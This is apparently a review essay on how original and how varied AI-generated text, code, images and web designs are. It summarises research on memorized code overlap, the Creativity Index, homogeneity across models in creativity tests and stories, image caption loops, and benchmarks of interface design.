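The most recent results come from *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026), which asked 13 current models to build 186 software projects from written specifications. Each specification described a real public project, but the model started with an empty folder and had no internet access, so any copying had to come from memory. For one attempt at each project, Ding and colleagues measured what share of the overlapping 12-token runs in the model's code also appeared in the original project's code.

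Some 12-token overlap is inevitable in code, because the standard loop opening `for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)` alone has 14 tokens. An overlap of more than half is much harder to explain without memorization.

| Model | Projects fully working | Highest overlap | Projects over 50% | Projects over 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.3% | 98% | 30 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.7% | 98% | 25 | 10 |
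| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.9% | 98% | 24 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | 42.3% | 95% | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.1% | 92% | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.2% | 14% | 0 | 0 |

The other seven models had no project over 50% either. Fable 5, which wrote van Gilst's sheepdog game, exceeded 50% on 16% of the projects. The Hacker News commenters who suspected copying could therefore be right, though nobody has run this test on the game.

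GPT-5.6 Sol completed nearly as many projects as Fable 5, and its overlap with the original text never exceeded 14% on any project, so a model doesn't need to copy that text to build software of this kind. Copying didn't reliably help either, since Opus 5's success rate was 9.6 percentage points higher on projects with heavy overlap than on the rest, but Fable 5's was about the same on both.

A model can also reproduce what a piece of code does without its wording. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, tested this on four open models. They chose functions, the small units that make up a program, with distinctive logic from the training data. They gave each model the start of a function and let it write the rest, then ran the original and the new version on up to ten different inputs. A function counted if three things were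 true:

- The two versions behaved identically on at least 80% of the inputs.
- Their wording was not nearly the same.
- An earlier version of the model, from before it trained on that data, failed to reproduce the behaviour.

The last condition matters because good programmers often arrive at the same solution independently. Between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions met all three conditions. Comparing the text would have missed over 90% of the functions that the run-time test flagged. These cases are rare, but they show that the model can keep a program's logic while changing its text.

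### The Creativity Index

Even if a text contains no long copied passage, it could still be a patchwork of short ones. Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, measure this with what they call the Creativity Index. It is based on n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For a text x and a minimum length L, they first compute its uniqueness:

uniq(x, L) = (words of x that are in no matching run of L or more words) / (all words of x)

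A run matches if it occurs in a reference collection of about 900 million web documents. The Creativity Index adds up uniqueness over a range of values of L.

For example, the sentence "The old dog slept by the door while the moon counted sheep" has 12 words. The longest runs of it found on the web might be "the old dog slept by the door" (seven words) and "by the door while the" (five words).

- At L = 5, both runs count and together cover nine words. Three are left, so the uniqueness is 3/12, or 0.25.
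- At L = 6 and L = 7, only the longer run counts. Five words are left, which gives 0.42 each time.
- At L = 8, nothing matches and the uniqueness is 1.

The sum from 5 to 8 is about 2.08. A sentence copied whole from the web would score 0, and one that shares no run of five words with the web would score 4.

Checking every possible run of words would be slow, so the search program finds the longest match from each starting word and uses it to shorten the next search. If words 1 to 7 occur together on the web, words 2 to 7 must too. A second version of the measure also accepts close paraphrases, which it finds by comparing embeddings of individual words. For well-known human works, Lu and colleagues removed documents that copied or quoted the work, because matches to those documents would have given writers such as Hemingway a score of zero.

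The study compared professional human writing with continuations by ChatGPT, LLaMA 2 Chat and three other models. Human writing scored higher on the index by 52% for novels, 31% for poems and 115% for speeches. When paraphrases counted as matches, the gap for novels grew to 102%. Telling ChatGPT to be bold and original made no significant difference. Post-training on human preferences lowered the models' index by 30% on exact matches but only 9% when paraphrases counted, so it seems to have narrowed their wording more than their content.

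Lu and colleagues suggest that models resemble DJs who remix existing tracks, while skilled authors resemble composers. Their own data make the contrast less sharp, because professional novelists also reuse a lot of common phrasing. When the researchers counted matches, including paraphrases, in only the 50 web documents that best covered each novel excerpt, the matches covered 67% of the words in the machine texts and 43% in the human ones.

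The human scores also varied. *The Hunger Games* scored 35% higher than *Twilight*, a larger difference than the 31% between human and machine poems. The study deliberately used mostly good human writers, so it doesn't compare models with average people.

Scores for later models are harder to interpret. GPT-4 had trained on newer and private text that the web collection lacked, which would have inflated its score. Lu and colleagues instead had three other models write continuations of 150,000 web sentences, and searched the continuations. By this measure, human novels scored 30% higher than GPT-4's. This search shows that GPT-4 writes like other models, but not that it takes its phrases from training data.

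In *CreativityPrism*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models up to GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, using the uniqueness measure among others. Their overall novelty score, which also covers tasks such as coding and mathematics, ranged from 0.336 for Qwen2.5-32B to 0.616 for DeepSeek-V3, and newer models tended to score higher. They warn that a newer model may have an advantage on such measures because it has learned from text newer than the reference collection. Part of the increase may therefore reflect an outdated collection rather than more original writing.

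### Whether unmatched wording is creative

The Creativity Index measures only the novelty of wording. Changing the example to "The elderly hound dozed beside the doorway while the moon counted sheep" could raise its exact-match score from 2.08 to 4, although the only new idea, the moon counting sheep, was already in the original sentence. A new idea can also be expressed in ordinary phrases.

In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested the objection with 26 professional writers. The writers read passages of fiction from the *New Yorker* and passages by two open models, OLMo and OLMo-2, whose training data anyone can search. They judged whether individual expressions were novel, made sense alone and made sense in context. An expression counted as creative if it met all three conditions. The writers gave 8,618 ratings, including those from a small follow-up with newer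 models.

Novel wording predicted creativity on average, but it was an unreliable guide to any single expression. The odds that a writer judged an expression creative roughly doubled with each standard deviation increase in n-gram novelty. Yet about 91% of the ratings for the most novel quarter of expressions were not "creative". A high share was to be expected, because the writers called only 7% of all expressions novel.

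One writer praised the line "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers" for its vivid physical metaphor, though it is made of common word sequences. GPT-5's "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs" had very unusual wording, but a reader found that it made no sense in context. For the two open models, more unusual wording was less likely to fit the context, while human writing showed no such trade-off. Training a model to raise its Creativity Index might therefore produce more nonsense along with more novelty.

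### What a search can miss

The training data of the leading models is closed, so outsiders have to search a substitute, usually a large collection of web pages. Liu and colleagues searched two web collections, totaling more than 8 trillion tokens, for the passages they had extracted. About 61% of the passages were in neither collection, and among those longer than 150 words, 90% were missing. Yet 80 of the 81 books were in known collections of pirated books. Someone who searched only the two web collections would have classed most of these copied passages as original.

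Lu and colleagues point out that the same fragment may occur in many documents, so finding a match in one doesn't prove that the model took it from there. This is a serious problem for five-word matches, though a minor one for 400-word passages.

Even a complete search of the training data would mostly find copied wording, pixels or code. A model could retell *Romeo and Juliet* on a space station without reusing any of Shakespeare's sentences, and an image generator could borrow a painting's composition while changing every pixel. Two programmers can write the same herding game with no lines in common, so searching for the sheepdog game's code would not show that its rules were familiar. Quite different code can also produce the same web page layout. Running programs side by side, as Meeus and colleagues did, catches some borrowed logic, but only when someone already has the original to run.

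## How alike machine-made stories, ideas and images are

The narrowness claim is that models' outputs, taken together, cover a small range. Searching for the sources of individual outputs can't test this, so researchers give many models, and preferably many people, the same open-ended task and measure how much the answers differ. Models' answers are usually more alike than people's, but the size of the gap depends a good deal on how researchers make the comparison.

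### Turning answers into distances

The neural network behind an embedding distance, called an embedding model, gives texts with similar meanings vectors (lists of numbers) that point in similar directions. Most of these studies measure how different two texts are by the cosine distance between their vectors u and v:

d(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The dot product u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The distance is 0 if the vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles.

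Suppose three models' answers to a question have the vectors (3, 4), (4, 3) and (0, 5), which all have length 5. For the first two, u · v = 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, so the distance is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. The other two pairs are 0.2 and 0.4 apart, and the average distance is 0.21. If three people's answers have the vectors (5, 0), (3, 4) and (0, 5), the distances are 0.4, 0.2 and 1, with an average of 0.53. The people's answers are more varied as a group, even though two of them have the same vectors as answers from the models. Real vectors have hundreds of entries, but the calculation is the same. Some researchers report cosine similarity instead, which is 1 minus the distance.

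The numbers depend on the embedding model, so figures from different studies aren't directly comparable. Embeddings respond to wording as well as meaning. In an example from *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026), two people suggested eating plenty of fruit to get fit, but phrased it so differently that their ideas were 0.63 apart. Two ideas from a language model, a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, were only 0.29 apart, largely because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and a companion app. Models phrase things more uniformly than people do, so this measure can exaggerate how alike their ideas are.

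### Tests with 22 models and 102 people

In some of the early evidence, published in 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser reported that writers who used ideas from GPT-4 produced more creative stories than people working alone, but that their stories were more alike. Those writers had all used the same model, and the computer engineer Emily Wenger wanted to know whether different models would lead people in different directions, according to Duke University's *LLMs Are Different. LLMs Are the Same*.

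Wenger and Kenett (2026), in *Large language models are homogeneously creative*, compared 22 models with 102 people on three standard creativity tests:

- In the Alternate Uses Task, people list creative uses for an everyday object. A book, for example, can be a doorstop or a fly swatter.
- In Forward Flow, they start from a given word and keep writing the next word that comes to mind, for up to 20 words.
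- In the Divergent Association Task, they name ten words that are as unrelated as possible.

The scores below come from Wenger and Kenett's preprint *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025). An automated measure rated the originality of each participant's answers by how far their meanings were from the prompt or from one another. To measure the distances between participants, Wenger and Kenett joined all of a participant's answers to a prompt into one string and embedded it. For this comparison they used only seven of the models, one from each developer, because models from the same developer may share training data. The seven included GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3 70B.

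| Test | Originality, models | Originality, people | Distance between models | Distance between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate Uses | 0.711 | 0.696 | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Forward Flow | 0.603 | 0.637 | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Divergent Association | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.665 | 0.819 |

The models were about as original as people when scored one at a time, but different models gave much more similar answers than different people did.

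Shared phrasing could explain some of this similarity. Wenger and Kenett therefore reworded the prompt until the models' uses were about as short as people's, which gave the figures in the table. They also compared only the one-word uses. The models' uses were still more alike than people's, but the gap on the Alternate Uses Task fell from 0.28 to 0.14. This confirms their result, as they say, but it also suggests that phrasing may account for a good part of the original gap.

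Asking models to be creative only partly closed the gap with people. When the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request) included a demand for bold answers and an offer of $200 for the top score, the distance between models rose from 0.46 to 0.58, compared with 0.74 for people. Even telling the models to be bland and unoriginal raised it slightly, to 0.49.

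### How a single answer can score well

The Divergent Association Task scores only how unrelated ten words are to one another, so a program that always printed the same ten well-chosen words would beat most people even though its output never varied. Real models behave a little like this. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) report in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* that one study of the task found the word "ocean" in more than 90% of the models' lists.

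That study, *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026), found that models beat the average person but not the most creative groups of people. Huang, Liu and Yang's review of research up to June 2026, *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* (2026), reached a similar conclusion. In most independent comparisons, models beat the average person on tests of this kind by about 0.5 to 2.6 standard deviations, but the top human performers still did better. At least one large study is an exception. Dawei Wang and others, cited by Patel and colleagues, compared 9,198 people with 215,542 model responses and found that people scored slightly higher on average on the Divergent Association Task.

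Several of these results come from old models. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, cite a 2024 study by Hubert and others in which GPT-4 outscored people, and a 2023 study by Koivisto and Grassini in which the best human ideas matched or beat those of the chatbots of the time. Their own comparison also began with GPT-4. Its ideas for student products were less varied than students' ideas, but seven times as likely to be among the 10% that customers most wanted to buy. The seven models Wenger and Kenett studied date from 2024 or earlier. The best people's lead may have shrunk since then, although *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* reports that scores rise by less and less as models get larger.

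### The Artificial Hivemind

Creativity tests are rather artificial, but Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, used requests that people had typed into a chatbot. They collected 26,070 open-ended requests and chose 100 for the main experiment, in which 25 models each answered every request 50 times. In 79% of cases, the average distance between a model's 50 answers to the same request was below 0.2. Answers from different models were also close, with average distances between 0.18 and 0.29 depending on the pair of models.

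Some answers matched word for word. Asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from competing companies, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a line of phone cases.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that these distances have nothing suitable to stand beside. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with the distances between answers to different requests, which are about 0.8 to 0.9. But any two sensible answers to the same request will be closer than that, because they share a topic and usually a length and tone. (The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* concedes that the random pairs are "not a matched baseline".)

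Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured the distance between answers that respond to the same request with different ideas. For instance, one metaphor might compare time to a river and another to a thief. The median distance was only about 0.28 to 0.30, so a small distance doesn't by itself show that two answers contain the same idea. Between 20% and 32% of these different-idea pairs were less than 0.2 apart. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61% of pairs of answers to the same request were that close, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. The models therefore do repeat themselves more than the shared topic explains, but by much less than the comparison with random pairs suggested.

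The metaphors about time are the best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind*. When Jiang and colleagues plotted the answers in two dimensions, most compared time to a river and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues gave 15 newer models a similar request 50 times each and had Claude Fable 5 label what each answer compared time to. The river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, and the next most common comparison, a sculptor, appeared in 18.4% (some answers offered several metaphors). In the answers from 43 models that Jiang and colleagues shared with Schaeffer's team, the river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%, and there were many other rare comparisons.

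Schaeffer and colleagues also express the spread as an effective number of ideas, exp(−Σ p ln p), where p is each idea's share of the total. Three equally common ideas give an effective number of 3. If one idea has 90% and two others have 5% each, it is about 1.5. The newer models' answers that committed to a single metaphor had an effective number of 1.86, which is extremely repetitive, at least for this request.

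Asking about time may be a particularly bad request, though. Of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, time produced the least varied answers within each model. People have also compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and nobody has measured how often they would do so when given this request. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid online participants, but dropped it because they suspected that most of the answers came from language models.

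The models' answers are still partly distinguishable. For each request, Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar answers and found that, on average, about eight models had written them. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that the average would be about 22 if each model's answers were indistinguishable from the others', and Jiang and colleagues put it at one if the models had nothing in common. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) likewise found that reviews written by six models fell into six separate clusters by style. Models with recognisably different styles can still use the same metaphor, such as time as a river.

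### Stories and the mean plot

A short answer gives a model little room to vary, so stories are a better test. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) uses 44 prompts from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where amateurs write stories based on each other's suggestions. Each prompt has two human stories of 200 to 300 words, posted within 15 minutes of each other, which makes it unlikely that either writer copied the other. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each wrote two stories per prompt.

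Thennal D K and Hatzel showed a judge a reference story and two others, and asked which of the two had a narrative more like the reference. Two human judges looked at each of 100 such triplets and agreed 86% of the time. When a model had written the reference and the choice was between a person's story and one by a different model, they chose the model's story 91% of the time.

To cover all 53,240 triplets, GPT-5 broke every story down into its themes, actions and outcomes, and a program compared embeddings of these. This method matched the human judges' choices 82% of the time. When the reference story came from a model, a human story was the closer match in only 9 to 17% of cases. For most of the larger models, a story was closer to the same model's other story 80 to 90% of the time. A human story was closer to the other human story 30.8% of the time, where chance would give 50%. This comparison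 isn't quite fair, because the two human stories had different authors. The similarity between different models' stories is better evidence, because those also come from different authors.

The 30.8% also means that a person's story usually resembled a model's story more than it resembled another person's. This pattern was strongest for the leading models. When GPT-5 judged triplets directly, its most confident choices matched a human story with the other human story only 6.8% of the time if the third story came from one of the four leading models, compared with 50% if it came from one of three small models. Thennal D K and Hatzel conclude that the leading models converge on a "mean" story.

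Geometry shows how a mean can have this effect. If three people's stories are the corners of a triangle with sides of length 1, a story at the centre is 0.58 from each corner. It is closer to every human story than any of them is to another, even though no person wrote anything like it. Another possible explanation is that models follow the prompt more closely than people do, which would put their stories near anything else written to that prompt. The human stories are popular amateur work, so the experiment doesn't show how the models compare with novelists.

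### Whether models are growing more alike

Patel and colleagues asked whether the sameness is fading as models improve. They tested 68 models from 12 developers, released between March 2023 and July 2026, on the Alternate Uses Task with ten objects and on the 100 real requests from *Artificial Hivemind*. They divided the 27 months in which these models had appeared into nine successive groups of three. Within each group, they compared every pair of models i and j from different developers, averaging the cosine distance over the P prompts:

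D(i, j) = (1/P) · Σ d(answer of i to prompt p, answer of j to prompt p)

They then fitted a straight line to these averages across the nine groups. On the Alternate Uses Task, the distance fell from about 0.50 in the earliest group to below 0.40 in the latest. On the real requests, it fell much less, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. To check that the result wasn't due to a developer with many models, they repeated the calculation 1,000 times, each time picking one model at random per developer in each group, and the slope was always negative.

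The direction is therefore fairly secure for these models and this measure, but its meaning is less clear. Each model answered each prompt only once, so the study can't separate a change in a model's usual answers from a change in how much its answers vary. Patel and colleagues used a single small embedding model, which represents each text as 384 numbers, and they had no group of people for comparison. The earliest groups contain few models, so each of those models strongly influences the line.

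The largest fall also comes from the task with the weakest measurement, because Patel and colleagues embedded each list of uses as one item. Suppose a list's vector is roughly the average of the vectors for its uses. Each use's vector has a part shared by all uses of a brick and an equally long part of its own, at right angles to everything else. Two different uses are then 0.5 apart, but two lists of four uses each, with no use in common, are only 0.2 apart, because averaging keeps the shared part and shrinks the rest. If newer models write longer lists, the distance could fall without any model repeating another's ideas. Patel and colleagues name response length among the checks they have yet to make.

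Terwiesch and colleagues tested models on ideas for student products costing less than $50. Newer models produced more varied ideas than older ones, though still less varied than people's. This trend seems to run opposite to the one Patel and colleagues found, but both could be true, because Terwiesch and colleagues measured the variety within each model's ideas, while Patel and colleagues measured how far apart different developers' models were. Each older model may have had its own small set of ideas, while newer models share a larger set.

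Patel and colleagues suggest that models are becoming less creative at open-ended tasks. Their data can't show that, because ten models could all improve and still become more alike. Even if every model were improving, growing similarity would matter to someone who consults several of them for a range of ideas.

### Pictures in a closed loop

The best-known experiment on pictures works like the game of telephone. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) connected the image generator Stable Diffusion XL to LLaVA, a model that describes pictures. The generator made a picture from a prompt, LLaVA described it in at most 50 words, and the description became the next prompt. The researchers started with 100 deliberately varied prompts and ran each for 100 rounds at each of seven temperatures, for a total of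 700 runs.

One run began with a prime minister studying strategy documents while trying to win public support for a fragile peace deal. The first picture showed what might be a politician in front of a newspaper. Later ones showed people reading in a library, then the library alone, and finally a luxurious red room with nobody in it. Other runs ended in stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals or city streets at night. The researchers called the result "visual elevator music" and sorted the final descriptions into 12 groups, which occurred at every temperature.

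The claim that all the runs reached "nearly identical" pictures is too strong. One of the 12 groups covers domestic scenes and food, while another covers sport. The sorting method would also divide any collection into groups, however varied, so the grouping alone doesn't show that the pictures are alike. But the run that began with a political crisis and ended with an empty room lost nearly everything specific about its prompt, and other runs lost their subjects in much the same way.

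Similar loops have behaved differently. In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026), successive pictures were much alike from the second round, while in *Analyzing Recursiveness in Multimodal Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the runs mostly hadn't settled after 40 rounds. The two studies used different models and measures, so we can't tell which difference mattered. Hintze and colleagues tested 16 combinations of four generators and four describing models, and all of them ended in groups of similar images. The choice of describing model accounted for 13.6% of the variation in how much the text changed from step to step, and the choice of generator for only 0.2%. Since they measured change in the descriptions, the describing model was always likely to matter more.

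Someone who asks an image generator for a picture writes the description and can change it if the picture comes out wrong. The closed loop removes both kinds of control. It shows which subjects survive repeated translation between pictures and short captions, but that doesn't mean a person who asks for a worried prime minister will get an empty room. People also lose detail when they pass stories along. Hintze and colleagues compare their runs with Frederic Bartlett's experiments, in which stories passed from person to person drifted towards what the tellers already expected.

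In *‘Visual elevator music’* (2026), the computer scientist Ahmed Elgammal grants that most people don't use image generators this way, and treats the loop as a test of what the systems keep when nobody intervenes, which seems right. Elgammal also argues that the systems pull towards the average even with human guidance, but an experiment without human guidance can't establish that. There is less evidence from ordinary use. *Exploring Language Patterns of Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) found that when users' prompts had more similar wording, the pictures were less varied, so some of the sameness may come from people asking for the same things.

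### One author against many

Many of these studies compare one model with many people, but individual writers and artists repeat themselves too. Suppose two stories by the same person are typically 0.3 apart, and two stories by different people are typically 0.6 apart. A model whose stories are 0.3 apart would be as varied as a typical writer, but a study that compared its stories with stories by different people would find it only half as varied as "humans".

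Some studies compare the output of one model with work by many people. In *Prompting Diverse Ideas* (2024), most of the machine's sets of 100 ideas came from a single GPT-4 session, while the human set combined ideas from separate individuals. Measuring how alike one author's works are can be hard, even for researchers who want to do it. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) describes an attempt to simulate literary production with a language model and compare the results with works by prize nominees. Too few authors had been nominated twice for the researchers to calculate a same-author figure. Adding short author biographies to the prompts lowered the average cosine similarity of the model's texts by more than 0.1. Within a genre, the machine texts were more varied on average than the human ones.

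Wenger and Kenett avoid most of the problem by comparing seven different models with many different people, and Thennal D K and Hatzel's result for stories by different models avoids most of it too. If each model were like a separate author, the models should have differed from each other about as much as people do, but they differed less. The objection therefore explains some of the reported gap, but not the gap that remains when the outputs come from different models.

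A fair comparison would have each person and each model do the same task several times under the same instructions. Researchers could then compare how much each person and each model repeats itself, and separately how much different people and different models overlap. Deng and colleagues came closest. People and models each proposed ten fitness products, one at a time, and could see their earlier ideas. For the models, a fresh session took the place of a new person. To avoid the trouble with embeddings, Deng and colleagues classified what each product was instead of comparing the wording of the descriptions. They used GPT-4o and repeated the study with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol.

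Within a session, models' later ideas tended to resemble their early ones, much as people's do. A model that first proposed a progress tracker, for example, might go on to propose more trackers. Models and people differed more across sessions. Each new person brought different knowledge, such as a birdwatcher's or a software engineer's, while every new model session drew on the same knowledge. When Deng and colleagues gave each session the background of a randomly chosen ordinary person, and had the model draft short titles and make them more different from one another before writing out its ideas, the models' ideas became more varied than people's.

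So the objection is partly right about product ideas, because the ideas from one session narrow much as one person's do. But starting a new session is more like asking the same person again than asking a second person. This repetition matters because so many people use the same systems. ChatGPT alone had more than 700 million weekly users by July 2025, according to Patel and colleagues. A human author who repeated themselves for that many readers would also make culture more uniform.

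Deng and colleagues' study covers only fitness products, and there seems to be no equivalent for stories or pictures. Researchers could fill the gap for stories fairly simply by asking a few dozen writers for several stories each and giving the models the same prompts.

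## How alike machine-made interfaces are

Web developers complained that generated pages looked alike before anyone had measured the similarity. devtake's *ai generated frontend slop* describes the usual signs: the Inter typeface, a gradient from indigo to purple, rounded corners, and three columns of cards with an icon on each. The Fountain Institute's *7 Tells that a UI is AI-Generated* adds cards inside other cards. Similarity is harder to judge in interfaces than in stories, because human designers also rely on conventions and users often benefit from them.

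### The purple gradient

Adam Wathan, who created Tailwind, a popular library of ready-made styles for web pages, blamed one of his own design choices for the purple in AI-generated interfaces. In August 2025, he posted an apology "for making every button in Tailwind UI bg-indigo-500 five years ago". Tailwind UI is a companion set of finished page parts, and "bg-indigo-500" is the code for a plain indigo background.

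According to GradientsHub's *AI Color Trend*, tutorials and open-source projects copied the colour, their code ended up in training data, and models learned to treat it as the normal choice for a web page. This is plausible, but GradientsHub cites no test of it and calls Wathan's post tongue-in-cheek. The Fountain Institute offers a different explanation, also untested, that purple-to-blue gradients were already the most common kind in marketing for technology products.

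A researcher could test Wathan's account by training one small model on web code and another on the same code with every indigo changed to green. Nobody seems to have done this. Even if the account is right, it explains only the colour, because copying plain indigo buttons wouldn't produce gradients or groups of three.

### From purple to cream

The stock look has since changed, at least for Anthropic's Claude models. For *Claude Frontend Aesthetics Benchmark*, the developer dmwyatt asked Claude for ten kinds of page, such as a coffee shop's site and a settings page, without any guidance on style. The font Inter appeared on eight of the ten pages, but the ten most used background colours were mostly near-black and included no indigo. These counts come from the pages' code. Three AI models also judged the pages and reported moderate or heavy use of cards in 59 of 60 evaluations. They noted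 serif headlines and terracotta accents on some pages, and purple glows on others.

In May 2026, a post on the blog of CodePen, a site where developers share code, described a new look that its writer found more widespread than the purple gradients ever were. The signs include one italic word in the main heading, a tiny line of capitals above it, and a solid button next to an outlined one. The writer had recognised the look at once on the websites of two restaurants in Bend, Oregon. The writer thought pages with this look were "undeniably much nicer" than earlier ones, but very alike.

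The CodePen writer suspected that the new look came from instructions Claude reads when someone asks it for a web page. According to Anthropic's *Frontend Design*, these instructions steer Claude away from "predictable purple gradients" and generic fonts. The instructions, which Anthropic also publishes, ban the font Inter by name and include a rule that no two designs should be the same. But the new look may not depend on them. jc-aiwiki's *claude prompting best practices*, a summary of Anthropic's guidance, describes cream backgrounds, serif headlines and a terracotta accent as the default style of one model, Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic's own *Prompting best practices* lists "design and frontend defaults" among the changes in Claude Sonnet 5.

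When a design tool is told to avoid one look, it seems to replace it with another. *Claude Design is just a 30,000-character prompt in a trench coat* quotes the instructions for Anthropic's design tool, which list the typefaces Inter and Fraunces, a serif, as overused. The tool then chose a different serif for one test site.

Tailwind hadn't faded from the web in the meantime. Willison (2026) quoted Wathan in January as saying that it was growing faster than ever. If indigo became less common on Claude's pages, it was probably because Anthropic changed its models or their instructions. The purple may have come from the training data, but that default could still be changed.

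### Design Creativity Bench

*Design Creativity Bench* (Rusia, Bhole and colleagues, October 2026) is the most thorough measurement. It gave 15 models 80 design tasks, each with two briefs that shared a goal and a kind of page but differed in business, brand and content. One brief is for a mortgage application page for a company called Hearthline, where a borrower, Maya Patel, is buying a $420,000 home. It leaves the colours, typeface and layout to the designer. Each model produced 160 pages, and human designers worked from the same briefs.

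To compare two pages, a program goes through four steps:

1. It divides each page into segments, such as a navigation bar or a table, and computes an embedding from a picture of each.
2. It pairs up similar segments across the two pages and leaves a segment unpaired if nothing on the other page is similar enough.
3. It adds up the similarities, with more weight for segments that are large or visible without scrolling.
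4. It compares the two colour schemes separately.

The similarity S of two pages is then

S = 0.9 · S_layout + 0.1 · S_colour

S_layout = Σ min(w_i, w_j) · s_ij / (the larger of the two pages' total weights)

where s_ij is the similarity of paired segments i and j, and w_i and w_j are their weights. The distance between the pages is 1 − S.

Suppose one page has a sidebar with weight 0.2 and a table with weight 0.6, and another has a sidebar and a grid of cards with the same weights. The sidebars are 0.9 similar, but the table and the cards are too different to pair. The layout similarity, S_layout, is then 0.2 × 0.9 / 0.8, or about 0.23. The pages are 0.70 apart if their colours are identical and 0.80 apart if their colours have nothing in common.

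Ordinary image embeddings are poor at this job because they place a reworded card and a rearranged card about equally far from the original. Rusia and colleagues therefore made tens of thousands of small edits to page segments. New text, spacing or colours shouldn't count as a new design, but deleting an element or turning a row into a column should. They trained an extra layer on top of the embeddings to be less sensitive to the first kind of edit and more sensitive to the second. This helped only modestly. When a segment was compared with two edited versions, one of each kind, the trained version rated the trivial edit as the closer match about 73% of the time, up from about 65%.

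For whole pages, the score matches people's judgments fairly well. Three reviewers compared two pairs of designs at a time and chose the pair that was more alike. The score matched their combined choice in 82.5% of the 80 clear cases, while the reviewers agreed with one another 85% of the time. The researchers had used these cases to choose the scoring method, but it did similarly well on 100 other pairs that they had not used to choose it.

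The benchmark reports three results for each model. Originality is the average distance between the model's pages and those that other companies' models made for the same brief. Creative range is the average distance between the model's own two pages for each task. The third result is the share of a brief's requirements that the model's pages meet, such as showing the right purchase price.

| | Originality | Creative range | Requirements met |
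|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.646 | 0.472 | 99.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.643 | 0.603 | 97.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.579 | 0.634 | 95.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.557 | 0.574 | 99.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.547 | 0.615 | 96.8% |
| All 15 models | 0.592 | 0.581 | 97.2% |
| Human designs | 0.764 | 0.902 | 98.0% |

All 15 models met more than 90% of the requirements, but none came close to the human designs on originality or range. GPT-6 Astra ranked first on originality and last on range because its pages differ from other models' pages but closely resemble one another. Across the 15 models, the originality and range rankings are essentially unrelated.

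GPT-6 Astra still comes first in the overall ranking because range counts for only a tenth of the diversity score. Rusia and colleagues reason that someone who wants a distinctive page wants it to differ from a typical generated page, which will usually come from another model. If model i makes a share s_i of all generated pages, two random pages come from the same model with probability Σ s_i². They estimate this probability at 0.10, using figures from OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models.

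OpenRouter doesn't record traffic from tools such as Claude Code, which connect directly to their maker's models. If the CodePen writer is right about how many new sites come from Claude Code, the true probability could be much higher. A single model that generated half of all pages would raise it to 0.25, and at that weight Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash overtake GPT-6 Astra.

### What originality and range measure

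The originality score doesn't account for earlier human work, so a model that copied an obscure template could score highly if no other model used it. The human figure of 0.764 is the distance between people's pages and models' pages. Rusia and colleagues didn't measure how much designers vary on the same brief, so the result shows that models' pages are more like each other than like the human ones, but not that people would differ more among themselves than models do.

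A page can also be unusual because it is bad. In an appendix, Rusia and colleagues add 18 more models. Seed 1.6 Flash has the highest originality score of all the models, 0.810, which is above the human designs, but it meets only 73.7% of the requirements, the lowest share of any model.

The benchmark mainly measures whether models repeat the structure of a page, so it provides little evidence about the original complaint. Colour can change the distance between two pages by 0.1 at most, and Rusia and colleagues trained part of the score to ignore changes in letter shapes. If a model switched from purple pages in Inter to cream pages in a serif font but kept the same arrangement of cards, its results would barely change.

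The gap in creative range is the larger of the two but harder to interpret. Several designers made the human set, and the paper doesn't say whether the same person made both designs for a task. It does say the set can't measure how much one designer repeats themselves. The human score of 0.902 may therefore come from comparing different people's designs, while each model's score comes from comparing its own designs. Studies of stories and ideas often have the same problem.

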